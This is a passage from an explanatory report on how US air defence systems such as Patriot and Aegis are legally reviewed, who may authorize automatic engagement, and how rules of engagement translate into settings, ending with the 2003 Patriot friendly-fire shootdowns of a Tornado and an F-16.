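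The proposal seems useful for catching a bad design early, but an adviser who has spent a year helping a firm may find it awkward to fault the result, and a firm that chooses when to ask for advice can avoid asking about its weakest component. A different lawyer should therefore sign the formal review. The proposal also does little when a commander moves the weapon to new surroundings and the software stays the same. It would help if the original review stated which targets, surroundings and error rate it covered, so that a field adviser could see when a planned use fell outside those limits.

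Other proposals are more directly about speed. In his letter about the update of Directive 3000.09, Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. His concern also applies to legal review, because a lawyer with less test data has less basis for saying that a weapon can distinguish its targets. Vincent reported that the counter-drone memo Hegseth reissued in November is meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding.

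### The lawyers and their independence

About 5,000 military lawyers serve on active duty in the United States, roughly one for every 260 service members, according to Baker and colleagues. They work at almost every level of command, but many spend their time on courts-martial, contracts, wills and landlord disputes, so the number who could advise an air defence commander is much smaller.

Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice of the Judge Advocates General or of lawyers in military units, but it does not stop a president or defense secretary from removing them. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had retired weeks earlier, so all three posts were vacant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military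 Legal Advice?* Hegseth called the dismissed lawyers potential "roadblocks" to the president's orders, Defense One (2026) reported.

These officers do not advise commanders in the field, so the dismissals did not directly remove a lawyer from any battery. But they oversee the training and careers of the lawyers who do, and under the regulations described in 2017 they were responsible for weapons reviews. A junior adviser might also reasonably conclude from the dismissals that objecting could harm their career. There is no public evidence of how far the dismissals have changed advice on air defence or autonomous weapons.

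On March 11, 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to divide legal work more sharply between uniformed and civilian lawyers. The Pentagon memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (Department of War, 2026), assigns the law of armed conflict to the Judge Advocates General and acquisition law to the civilian general counsels. It does not mention weapons reviews, which apply the law of armed conflict during an acquisition, so the services could reasonably assign them to either group.

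Hegseth justifies the change by arguing that duplicated legal offices had pulled military lawyers away from advising commanders. Returning lawyers to that work would help commanders get the kind of advice that automatic mode needs, and the memo requires any changes to preserve the lawyers' statutory independence. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reports that current and former military lawyers feared the aim was to weaken legal oversight.

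The stated aim is also hard to reconcile with the government's use of roughly 600 of the same lawyers as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors, reported in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June House lawmakers dropped a provision to limit such assignments. A Senate measure would have the assignments investigated.

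Three later changes bear on the legal corps:

- In May 2026 Hegseth announced a panel to review the whole military legal system. He had disbanded an independent panel that reported to Congress the year before, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). In early November the Pentagon was still calling the new review "forthcoming".
- In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced his retirement nearly a year early, citing family reasons (Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). That office has a seat on the working group that supports the senior review of autonomous weapons.
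- From September 1 the Air Force's top lawyer withdrew 55 years of headquarters legal opinions as precedent, as Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*, reported. The Air Force explained that many relied on outdated rules and that it had published none since 2021.

The Air Force's decision is probably the least important of these for autonomous weapons. The opinions answered specific questions from the field, mostly on matters such as promotions, discharges and grievances, and Savage was told that they had never been binding on future cases.

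### What is secret

The Pentagon has explained how it organizes weapons reviews but does not routinely publish the reviews. Some weapons belong to special access programmes, which are more secret than ordinary classified work. According to the 2017 answers, the Air Force's civilian general counsel handled reviews of those weapons and would involve the top uniformed lawyer "as appropriate". Detailed rules of engagement and the criteria that air defence computers use are generally classified, and legal advice to a commander is normally confidential. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a lawyer saw the settings before a battery went to automatic mode, what the lawyer advised, or whether the commander followed the advice.

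## Engagement authority and rules of engagement

Only someone with engagement authority can order or permit fire at a particular target, though a military lawyer can advise on the decision. In the US armed forces, the joint force commander, who runs an operation involving several services, holds this authority and delegates it down the chain of command. Rules of engagement limit what each holder may permit.

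### Identifying, preparing and firing

*Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), the air defence doctrine that the US services share, distinguishes engagement authority from two lesser powers. *Identification authority* is the power to label an unknown track as, for example, friendly, neutral or hostile. *Commit authority* is the power to make a unit prepare to engage, by sending a fighter to intercept or having a battery track and target the object. A commander with commit authority needs further permission to fire, and one who also holds engagement authority must still make the decision to fire separately. The Joint Chiefs reissued the doctrine in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed.

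These powers are separate from physical control of the launcher, so a battery crew may be able to fire at a track that it has no authority to engage. In the F-18 shootdown, the tactical director intended roughly a commit decision, but automatic mode turned it into an engagement.

Dividing the powers to identify targets, authorize fire and carry it out among different people adds checks, but it also lets one person's mistake affect the others' decisions. If someone at headquarters wrongly labels a track hostile, the commander who permits fire relies on the label, and the crew relies on the permission. The commander and crew may both stay within their authority and the rules, even though the commander knows nothing about the track beyond its label.

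### Down the chain

The joint force commander normally delegates engagement authority to an area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across the theatre. A large theatre may also have regional and sector commanders below the area commander. The authority can then pass to a battalion's fire direction centre (the part of its command post that controls fire) and finally to a single battery. The area commander must specify the conditions and limits of any delegation.

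In Patriot operations, an Army fire control officer normally works alongside the regional or sector command and links it to the tactical directors at the battalions. This officer passes on firing orders and monitors what the batteries are tracking and engaging.

How far down the chain of command engagement authority is delegated depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units at the lowest level may engage cruise missiles and drones, and individual batteries may engage ballistic missiles, but authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher. A Patriot crew might therefore be authorized to fire at a ballistic missile but need permission to fire at an aircraft.

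Under *centralized control*, a battery must request permission to engage each track. Under *decentralized control*, the higher headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only when necessary, for example to stop it from engaging a friendly aircraft. A crew supervising automatic mode has much the same role, so when a battery operates in automatic mode under decentralized control, both the crew and the headquarters can stop an engagement, but neither has to approve it.

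The doctrine also classes a battery's operations as *autonomous* when the battery has lost all contact with its headquarters, a usage unrelated to autonomous weapons. The battery's commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the last rules and orders received.

### How sure a battery must be

A weapons control status is a standing order that sets how sure air defence units must be before they fire:

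- *Weapons free*: units may fire at any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. This is the normal status.
- *Weapons hold*: units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status and can delegate the power to change it. Different statuses can apply at once, such as "weapons free" for ballistic missiles and "weapons tight" for aircraft.

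Positive identification relies on evidence about the object itself, such as a visual sighting, sensor data indicating its type, or a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft electronically and identifies friendly replies. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or set incorrectly.

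Under procedural identification, commanders assign routes, heights and times, and an aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly. One that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Defenders can therefore mistake a damaged friendly aircraft taking a short cut home for an enemy, or an enemy who has learned the routes for a friend. The Joint Chiefs accept that this method increases the risk of friendly fire and leave the commander to weigh it. During a mass raid, a commander may settle for weaker identification so that fewer attackers get through.

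Patriot and Aegis can also assign identities automatically. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can lead crews to shoot at friendly or civilian aircraft, or to spare enemy ones.

### The same track under free, tight and hold

Suppose a Patriot battery guarding an air base detects an unidentified track 80 kilometres away. It is flying towards the base at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, and will arrive in a little over five minutes. It does not respond to IFF and is outside every assigned route. Suppose too that the battery holds engagement authority for aircraft, which would be unusual, so it does not have to ask the sector for permission.

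| Status | Nobody has identified the track | Someone with authority labels it hostile | It shows hostile intent towards the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | May fire | May fire | May fire |
| Tight | May not fire | May fire | May fire in self-defence |
| Hold | May not fire | May fire only if ordered | May fire in self-defence |

Under a weapons free status, a broken transponder could be enough to get an aircraft shot down. The law of war still requires feasible precautions, so a crew with five minutes and a working radio should try to find out who is in the aircraft.

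How much weapons tight restricts a battery depends largely on the criteria for declaring a track hostile. If the approved criteria treat any silent aircraft outside the routes as hostile, this track already meets them, and the battery may fire as soon as someone with identification authority labels it hostile. Weapons tight would then permit nearly as much as weapons free, so an investigator who learns that a battery was at weapons tight still needs to see the criteria.

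Under weapons hold, the crew may fire only in self-defence or when ordered to, even if the target has been correctly labelled hostile.

### Self-defence

Now suppose the aircraft is 25 kilometres away. It turns straight towards the battery, descends, ignores radio warnings and points a targeting radar at the launchers. At its current speed it is 100 seconds away.

US unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their unit and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever the weapons control status. The rules for a particular mission can extend this defense to other people.

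Most real rules of engagement are classified, so the best public guide to how they work is the set of model rules in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). The drafters, who came from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces, wrote them so that officers from different countries could train together without showing each other secret documents. Almost all their reviewers thought that real rules had to stay classified. Some of the supporting detail is not public either. For example, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual that four US services share, has appendices stored on the military's classified network.

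The handbook defines a hostile act as an attack and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent one. Hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack. The person deciding must reasonably believe, based on the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile, closing to weapon release range, and ignoring warnings. Cole and colleagues stress that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent exists.

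In this example, the turn and descent are weak evidence. An airliner making an emergency landing at the base might do both, and might also be silent. The targeting radar is much stronger evidence, because an airliner does not carry one. If the aircraft then launches a missile at the battery, that is a hostile act, and the crew no longer has to infer the pilot's intent.

The model rules also permit force in self-defence only if gentler measures have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. With 100 seconds left, the crew might have time for one or two radio calls. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard to call, and the Joint Chiefs advise that rules of engagement should normally allow units to fire immediately at ballistic and cruise missiles they detect.

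Countries differ on whether unit self-defence is a duty or only a right, and some let higher commanders restrict it. Two allied batteries beside the same runway could therefore have different permissions to fire on the same aircraft. The Joint Chiefs suggest that allied units with poor means of identification may have to be limited to firing in self-defence.

### Turning rules into settings

Rules of engagement can restrict an automated weapon by mode, area, time and class of target. The Sanremo handbook is a menu of rules with blanks for planners to fill in. One rule permits attacks on declared hostile forces within a specified area, and another permits deadly force against specified units that enter a zone without permission. The identification rules range from visual identification only to any combination of 13 means, including IFF, thermal imaging and the track's origin and behaviour.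 Planners can also mark a rule as "retained", so that nobody may use it until a named higher commander approves, perhaps for a single case or a single night.

None of the handbook's series of rules covers automatic modes, but the handbook has spare numbers for planners' own rules. A rule in the same style might permit automatic engagement of ballistic missiles in one sector from 22:00 to 04:00 and require semi-automatic mode for everything else.

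A crew can follow that rule as written, but it has no effect on the battery's computer until someone translates it into settings. Someone has to select automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, enter the boundaries of the sector, and make sure that the computer's criteria for a ballistic missile match what the commander meant. If the computer has no setting for the hours, someone also has to remember to change the mode at 04:00.

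Under the handbook, commanders may apply the rules more strictly than written but may not authorize their forces to exceed them. A mistyped boundary can cause forces to exceed the rules without anyone authorizing it. If the handbook's rules do not mention an action, forces have no authority to take it except in self-defence, whereas a weapon in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its criteria, including cases nobody considered when choosing them.

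Some rules of engagement are hard to translate into software settings. An engineer could turn "attack profile" into a speed, a heading and a rate of descent, but the same numbers might fit an airliner on approach. A reasonable belief based on all the circumstances is even harder to turn into a setting. For example, a commander may know that a friendly pilot reported a dead transponder ten minutes ago, but the computer will not use that information unless someone enters it.

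US doctrine partly provides for translating rules of engagement into system settings. The joint force commander is supposed to approve the parameters for identification, including automatic identification, along with the rules of engagement. This makes a senior officer answerable for the criteria, which seems right, but somebody still has to load them correctly at every battery and update them when the rules change.

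Changes of weapons control status are a particular weak point. The Joint Chiefs note that US forces generally send them by voice and text chat rather than over the tactical data links that connect their systems. If the status changes from "free" to "hold", the message goes to the crew, so a battery in automatic mode may keep firing under the old criteria until the crew changes its mode or settings.

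A "cease fire" order stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles, if the system allows it. A commander who has just realized that the target is friendly therefore needs to order "hold fire".

### Headquarters or the battery

A headquarters can compare several radars, check flight plans and talk to the units that control friendly aircraft, so it may notice that only one battery can see a supposed missile. A joint force commander may also keep engagement authority at a high level so that a junior unit does not escalate a conflict by accident. The disadvantages are that decisions take longer and depend on communications. In the example, a battery could probably get an answer from its sector while the aircraft was five minutes away, but perhaps not in the last 100 seconds, especially if six other batteries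 were asking about their own tracks.

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) favours giving responsibility to the lowest possible level. It cautions that direct control of missions by senior commanders using modern communications may fail in intense combat. The warning applies most strongly to offensive missions and only partly to air defence, because a pilot can often see things that headquarters cannot, whereas a missile crew watching a screen may well know less than the sector does.

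The Joint Chiefs say a headquarters should keep engagement authority if it can manage the battle adequately, given the threat and the complexity of the engagements. This is sensible, but a headquarters may not discover that it can't manage the battle until the raid has started.

Delegation is riskiest when a battery loses contact, because its commander takes on full responsibility just as information from everyone else stops arriving. One precaution would be a standing order that any battery out of contact goes to weapons hold for aircraft. But enemy aircraft could then fly past the battery unharmed if the enemy jammed its radios, as long as they did not threaten the battery or the forces around it.

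The usual American practice of letting units engage ballistic missiles on their own authority, but requiring higher approval for aircraft, seems reasonable. A ballistic missile leaves little time to ask, and few friendly objects fly like one. An aircraft usually leaves more time and is much more likely to be friendly or civilian, so checking with a higher command is more useful. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders moved further towards central control by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to engage.

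US policy on defence against drones has moved towards giving local commanders more authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* allows an air base commander with delegated authority to defend the base independently or as part of the wider air defence system. For bases inside the United States, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* lets commanders act against drones beyond the fence line and states that the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria". According to C-UAS Hub's *JIATF 401 Issues Updated Counter-Drone Guidance for US Military Installations*, commanders may judge hostile intent from the totality of the circumstances, and unauthorized surveillance of designated facilities now counts as a threat.

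Local discretion makes more sense here than for crewed aircraft, because small drones can appear with little warning and jamming a hobbyist's drone by mistake is far less serious than shooting down an airliner. But broad criteria are hard to turn into settings for an automated weapon, and an investigator would have little to measure the commander's decision against.

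## Authority to switch air defences into automatic engagement

An order to fire normally covers one target, but switching an air defence system into automatic mode covers every later track that fits the criteria until someone changes the mode or the settings. A commander who turns on automatic mode at 22:00 has in effect used what they knew then to approve a shot at 03:00.

It therefore matters a good deal who may activate automatic engagement and who sets the criteria for it. Public documents explain fairly clearly what the modes do, but they are much less clear about who may order them.

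### What Patriot does in each mode

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot crews, describes both modes in detail. It predates the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, so it mainly covers firing at aircraft, and parts of it will be out of date.

During an air battle, an officer and an enlisted operator run a battery from two consoles in a truck-mounted shelter. The computer labels each track, rules out those it may not engage, works out which of the others threaten a site the battery is defending, and puts those in a queue, which it re-evaluates every second. In semi-automatic mode, the operator works down the queue and presses a button to engage each target. In automatic mode, the computer engages the queued targets itself, and the crew mostly monitors, though it can still engage other targets by hand.

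Automatic mode also removes some small judgements that operators make before they press the button to fire. For example, the computer predicts whether a target may fly behind a hill before the interceptor reaches it. The Army advised operators to wait for a clearer shot in such cases because the missile could be wasted, but the computer does not wait in automatic mode.

The weapons control status determines which tracks the computer engages in automatic mode. Under weapons hold, it engages none. Under weapons tight, it engages tracks labelled hostile, and under weapons free it also engages unknown ones. If a battery is already in automatic mode, changing its status from tight to free lets it fire at unidentified aircraft that threaten a defended site. The battalion can make this change from its own console for all six of its batteries, whose computers accept it automatically. An officer who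 was comfortable with automatic mode under weapons tight could then be supervising a system with much broader permission to fire, without having changed any settings.

When the battery identifies tracks automatically, as the Army preferred, the labels come from a points system. A track gains points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited zone. A track that gives a valid reply to an encrypted IFF query is labelled a friend regardless of its points. Crews cannot change the points for each sign, but they can choose between three sets of values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The same aircraft might be labelled unknown under one set and hostile under another.

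Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a crew that approves each shot in semi-automatic mode may still be relying on the computer's label.

Before launch, a crew can stop automatic fire by selecting weapons hold, relabelling the track as a friend or returning to semi-automatic mode. After launch, the 1987 manual lists one drastic option, turning off the radar. This destroys every missile the battery has in flight, but the battery loses every track, so a crew that did it to save one aircraft during a raid would leave the defended site exposed. Turning off the radar may also work less well with newer interceptors that carry their own seekers.

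### Aegis, a close-in gun and Iron Dome

On Aegis ships, crews activate sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, match them to Patriot's modes. Under *Auto SM* (for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor), the computer picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, which has to engage each one manually. Under *Auto-Special*, the computer fires at threats that meet set parameters unless someone halts the engagement.

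Three further doctrines deal with tracks before anyone considers firing, and a crew can activate them separately or together. One sends IFF queries to aircraft in a chosen area. Another assigns identities using location, speed, course and IFF replies. The third, *Drop-Track*, removes tracks from the display if they look like errors, such as weather clutter. This helps on a crowded screen, but a badly chosen rule could hide a real aircraft from the crew.

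| System and mode | What the software does | What a human must do | How the crew stops fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Ranks targets | Engage each target | Does not press the button |
| Patriot, automatic | Ranks targets and fires | Nothing after selecting the mode | Changes the status, label or mode, or aborts in flight |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Finds threatening targets and alerts the crew | Engage each target | Does not engage |
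| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the parameters | Nothing after activation | Halts the engagement |
| Phalanx, automatic | Finds, tracks and fires at fast objects closing on the ship | Nothing after activation | Orders the gun to hold fire |
| Iron Dome, as usually described | Predicts where a rocket will land and recommends an interception | Approve the launch | Withholds approval |

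The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence, with an effective range of about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so nobody can sensibly approve individual bursts. The gun has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system of its own and classifies threats mainly by how they move. In practice, people decide when to turn on automatic fire and judge whether friendly aircraft will stay clear.

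Israel's Iron Dome deals mainly with short-range rockets, many of which land in open ground. Its computer recommends an interception only when the predicted impact point is somewhere worth defending. This narrows the operator's task considerably, but they still have only seconds to approve a launch and no easy way to check the prediction.

### Who may order automatic mode

Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, operators choose Patriot's engagement mode according to their unit's tactical standing operating procedures. Public manuals do not appear to reserve the decision for a particular rank. This is odd, because the choice of mode can matter as much as weapons control status, and the authority for that status is publicly assigned to a senior officer, the area air defence commander.

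Several levels of command share control of the parameters. In 1987, the preferred arrangement was for the battalion to enter the defended sites, identification criteria and weapons control areas, and send them to its batteries by data link. Each battery added details such as the position and direction of its own radar. But during a battle, either person at a battery's consoles could change the set of identification points or switch a zone on and off.

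An enlisted operator could therefore physically change identification settings that are formally under the joint force commander's authority. There may be good reasons for this, since a battery that has lost contact cannot ask the commander to fix a badly drawn zone. But the record would then have to include who changed each setting, when, and on whose order.

A higher command can also effectively rule out automatic mode by requiring a battery to get permission for each shot, unless it gives that permission in advance. When Patriot units lost their engagement authority in 2003, they needed the Air Force's permission for every shot, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

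The captain of a US warship is responsible for the use of its weapons and can delegate authority to fire to a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence when the captain is elsewhere. But the Navy does not seem to have published who may activate Auto-Special or who must approve its parameters. There is also little public information on who may put Phalanx into automatic fire, or on whether an Israeli commander can let Iron Dome launch without an operator's approval. The Pentagon's senior review exempts most defensive systems, so it would not normally settle these questions for American ones.

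### Different defaults in the Army and Navy

The Army has changed its policy on automatic mode several times. It fielded Patriot in January 1984 with guidance not to use the mode. Hawley recalls that some people in the Army preferred automatic operation at the time, though his own early research counted against it. The policy no longer held in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official Army guidance.

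The justification they quote from that guidance concerns ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for decisions. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. The policy then began to change again. In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter to the editor in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic operation.

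Making automatic mode the default changes who has to justify their choice. With a semi-automatic default, someone has to decide that the threat warrants automatic fire, and an investigator can later ask why. An automatic default leaves the system free to fire without approval even if a tired crew has made no decision, and an officer who switches to semi-automatic mode may have to explain any missile that gets through.

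The Navy had comparable technology but relied more on human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify an air track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised crews to have as many friendly aircraft as possible look at a contact that did not reply.

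The same manual also told crews to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. The Navy's preference for human decisions therefore did not always mean caution, and it did not prevent mistaken shootdowns by USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024.

### How many seconds a human has

Suppose a battery defending an air base faces one of two threats. The first is a ballistic missile falling straight towards it at 1,500 metres per second. The radar first sees the missile 90 kilometres away, and the battery has to intercept it at least 15 kilometres out. The second is an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second. The radar first sees it 80 kilometres away, and the battery wants to intercept it at least 25 kilometres out, before the aircraft can release a weapon. In both cases, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and the system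 needs ten seconds to form and classify a track. These are round numbers, not Patriot's actual performance.

| | Ballistic missile | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to arrival | 60 s | 320 s |
| Minus the time it would spend inside the interception line | 10 s | 100 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight time | 15 s | 25 s |
| Minus tracking and classification | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Left for a human decision** | **25 s** | **185 s** |

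Patriot's computer does a similar calculation for each target. It takes the time until the target could reach the defended site, subtracts the interceptor's flight time, and shows the operator how many seconds remain before the last useful launch. It treats anything under ten seconds as critical.

If one person needs ten seconds to check a supposed ballistic missile, by looking at the track's history and asking the battalion a quick question, that person can judge two in 25 seconds. If checking an aircraft takes 30 seconds, because the crew tries IFF again and makes a radio call, one person can judge six in 185 seconds.

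If eight ballistic missiles arrive together, the operator has about three seconds for each. Pressing the engage button might take two seconds, so the operator could approve all eight shots in time, but only without checking them.

Faster missiles leave even less time for a human decision. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) puts Scuds in a class of missiles with ranges from 200 to 900 kilometres. A missile at the top of that class might arrive at about 3,000 metres per second. Under the same assumptions, it would take 30 seconds to arrive, and the tracking, the interceptor's flight and the last 15 kilometres would use up all of that time, leaving none for a human decision.

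Crews do not always have three minutes to respond to an aircraft, either. If hills hide the aircraft until it is 30 kilometres away, the battery cannot intercept it 25 kilometres out, even if the computer fires at once. If the commander accepts an interception at 15 kilometres, the crew has 35 seconds before it must fire.

This arithmetic is a good reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Requiring an operator to approve each shot in a salvo causes delay, adds little knowledge, and makes the operator answerable for decisions they had no time to make. In 1987 the U.S. Army made a related argument that automatic identification, with well-chosen criteria, was faster, more reliable and more consistent than manual identification, and left operators free to study unusual cases.

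A policy that accounts only for mistaken shots leaves out the deaths that can result from failing to fire. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx gun was in standby.

### What Patriot took from Safeguard

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the logic for automatic mode came from. The engineer said it was adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and its computer largely controlled the battle once someone gave it permission to start.

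That design was reasonable for nuclear war. A mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a warhead that got through, and there was little else at that altitude to hit. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and radar interference, where a mistaken shot can kill people on its own side. Hawley thinks its algorithms were too "brittle" for this environment, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

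He also argues that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" for operators to influence the computer's choices during an engagement.

The 1987 manual describes many settings, including zones, corridors, priorities, points and control statuses, but most of them are useful to an operator who can foresee a problem. For example, an operator who knows that friendly aircraft will refuel over a certain valley can put a weapons hold zone there. Operators have far fewer options when they have 25 seconds and a vague suspicion about one track. They can relabel the track or stop automatic fire altogether, but they first have to be confident enough to overrule the system during what may be a real attack.

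Automatic mode can also deprive the crew of time they would have had to decide, even though automation is supposed to help when there is no time for a human. In the aircraft example, a person has about three minutes to make enquiries. But Patriot's computer sets the launch time according to the chance of a kill and the urgency of protecting the site, so it may fire long before those three minutes have passed.

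Hawley's objection and the time budget conflict less than they seem to, because he makes an exception for ballistic missiles and the time budget gives little reason to use automatic mode on most aircraft seen at long range. The harder problem is telling missiles from aircraft. In his 2011 letter, Hawley wrote that tests before 2003 had already shown that Patriot did not always classify tracks accurately. Limiting automatic fire to missiles does not solve that problem, as the F-18 case showed.

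### Narrower permissions

Commanders can choose options between full automation and approving every shot. The most obvious is to restrict automatic fire to ballistic missiles, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. To guard against false missile tracks, commanders could also require a second radar to detect the object independently before the system may fire. Patriot's battalion computer already compares tracks from different batteries. The extra check would take some time, though, and a battery operating alone could not use it. It would also fail if the same interference affected both radars.

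A commander can also restrict automatic fire by area. In the 1987 version of Patriot, a crew could leave most of the sky at weapons tight and draw weapons hold zones around places with friendly traffic. The computer would not fire automatically at anything inside a zone, but the crew could still engage a hostile aircraft there by hand. A zone worked only if the crew had activated it and turned on a separate switch that made the computer take zones into account, so a display of the zones in force would matter as much as the ability to draw them.

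Time limits are harder to get right. A permission that expires every hour makes someone reconsider it, but it might expire in the middle of a raid. Tying the permission to warning of an attack would be better. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres is in the air for about four minutes, so if another sensor reports the launch promptly, a battery could stay in semi-automatic mode until a missile is on its way. This would expose far less air traffic to automatic fire, but the battery would depend on receiving the warning, so the commander would need a different rule for when the link is down.

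Alternatively, the computer could prompt the crew to approve or veto each shot and, if nobody answered, fire on its own only when, say, five seconds remained before the last useful launch. In the example above, this would give the crew 20 seconds to veto a shot at the ballistic missile. For an aircraft, the battery could instead hold fire if nobody answered. The main drawbacks are that the battery would intercept missiles closer in, would often lose the chance of a second shot, and might have to launch many interceptors at the last moment during a salvo.

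Waiting makes most sense when the battery faces a single doubtful track and has time to spare. Against a large salvo, a commander might reasonably decide not to wait, but a named person needs to be responsible for that decision, just as for the decision to fire.

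## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). They shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen, because each time the operators' screens showed a target that the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot.

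### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. The main public account of the shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses.

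A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The track was actually a Tornado aircraft, and both men aboard died instantly.

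The Patriot computer assigned the symbol using criteria based on how a track was flying and whether it answered IFF. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Nobody could have been sure of that in the first days, but the absence of Iraqi aircraft might have made a lone anti-radiation missile seem less likely.

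An IFF reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known to use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped Mode 1 replies too.

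The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. That may be why they lacked the codes. The board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Tornado was following the published procedures for speed and height on its return, but those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

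If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the track as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting also seems much riskier to people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The British account is more useful because it explains how a crew could follow the rules and still kill two allies.

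### The F-16 and the standby rule

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody, Fox News reported. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed it was an enemy battery. The incident came within two days of a Patriot crew firing at a friendly aircraft it had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

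The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, found that many allied pilots by then considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

It was after the Tornado that Patriot units adopted the standby rule, under which nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

### The F-18

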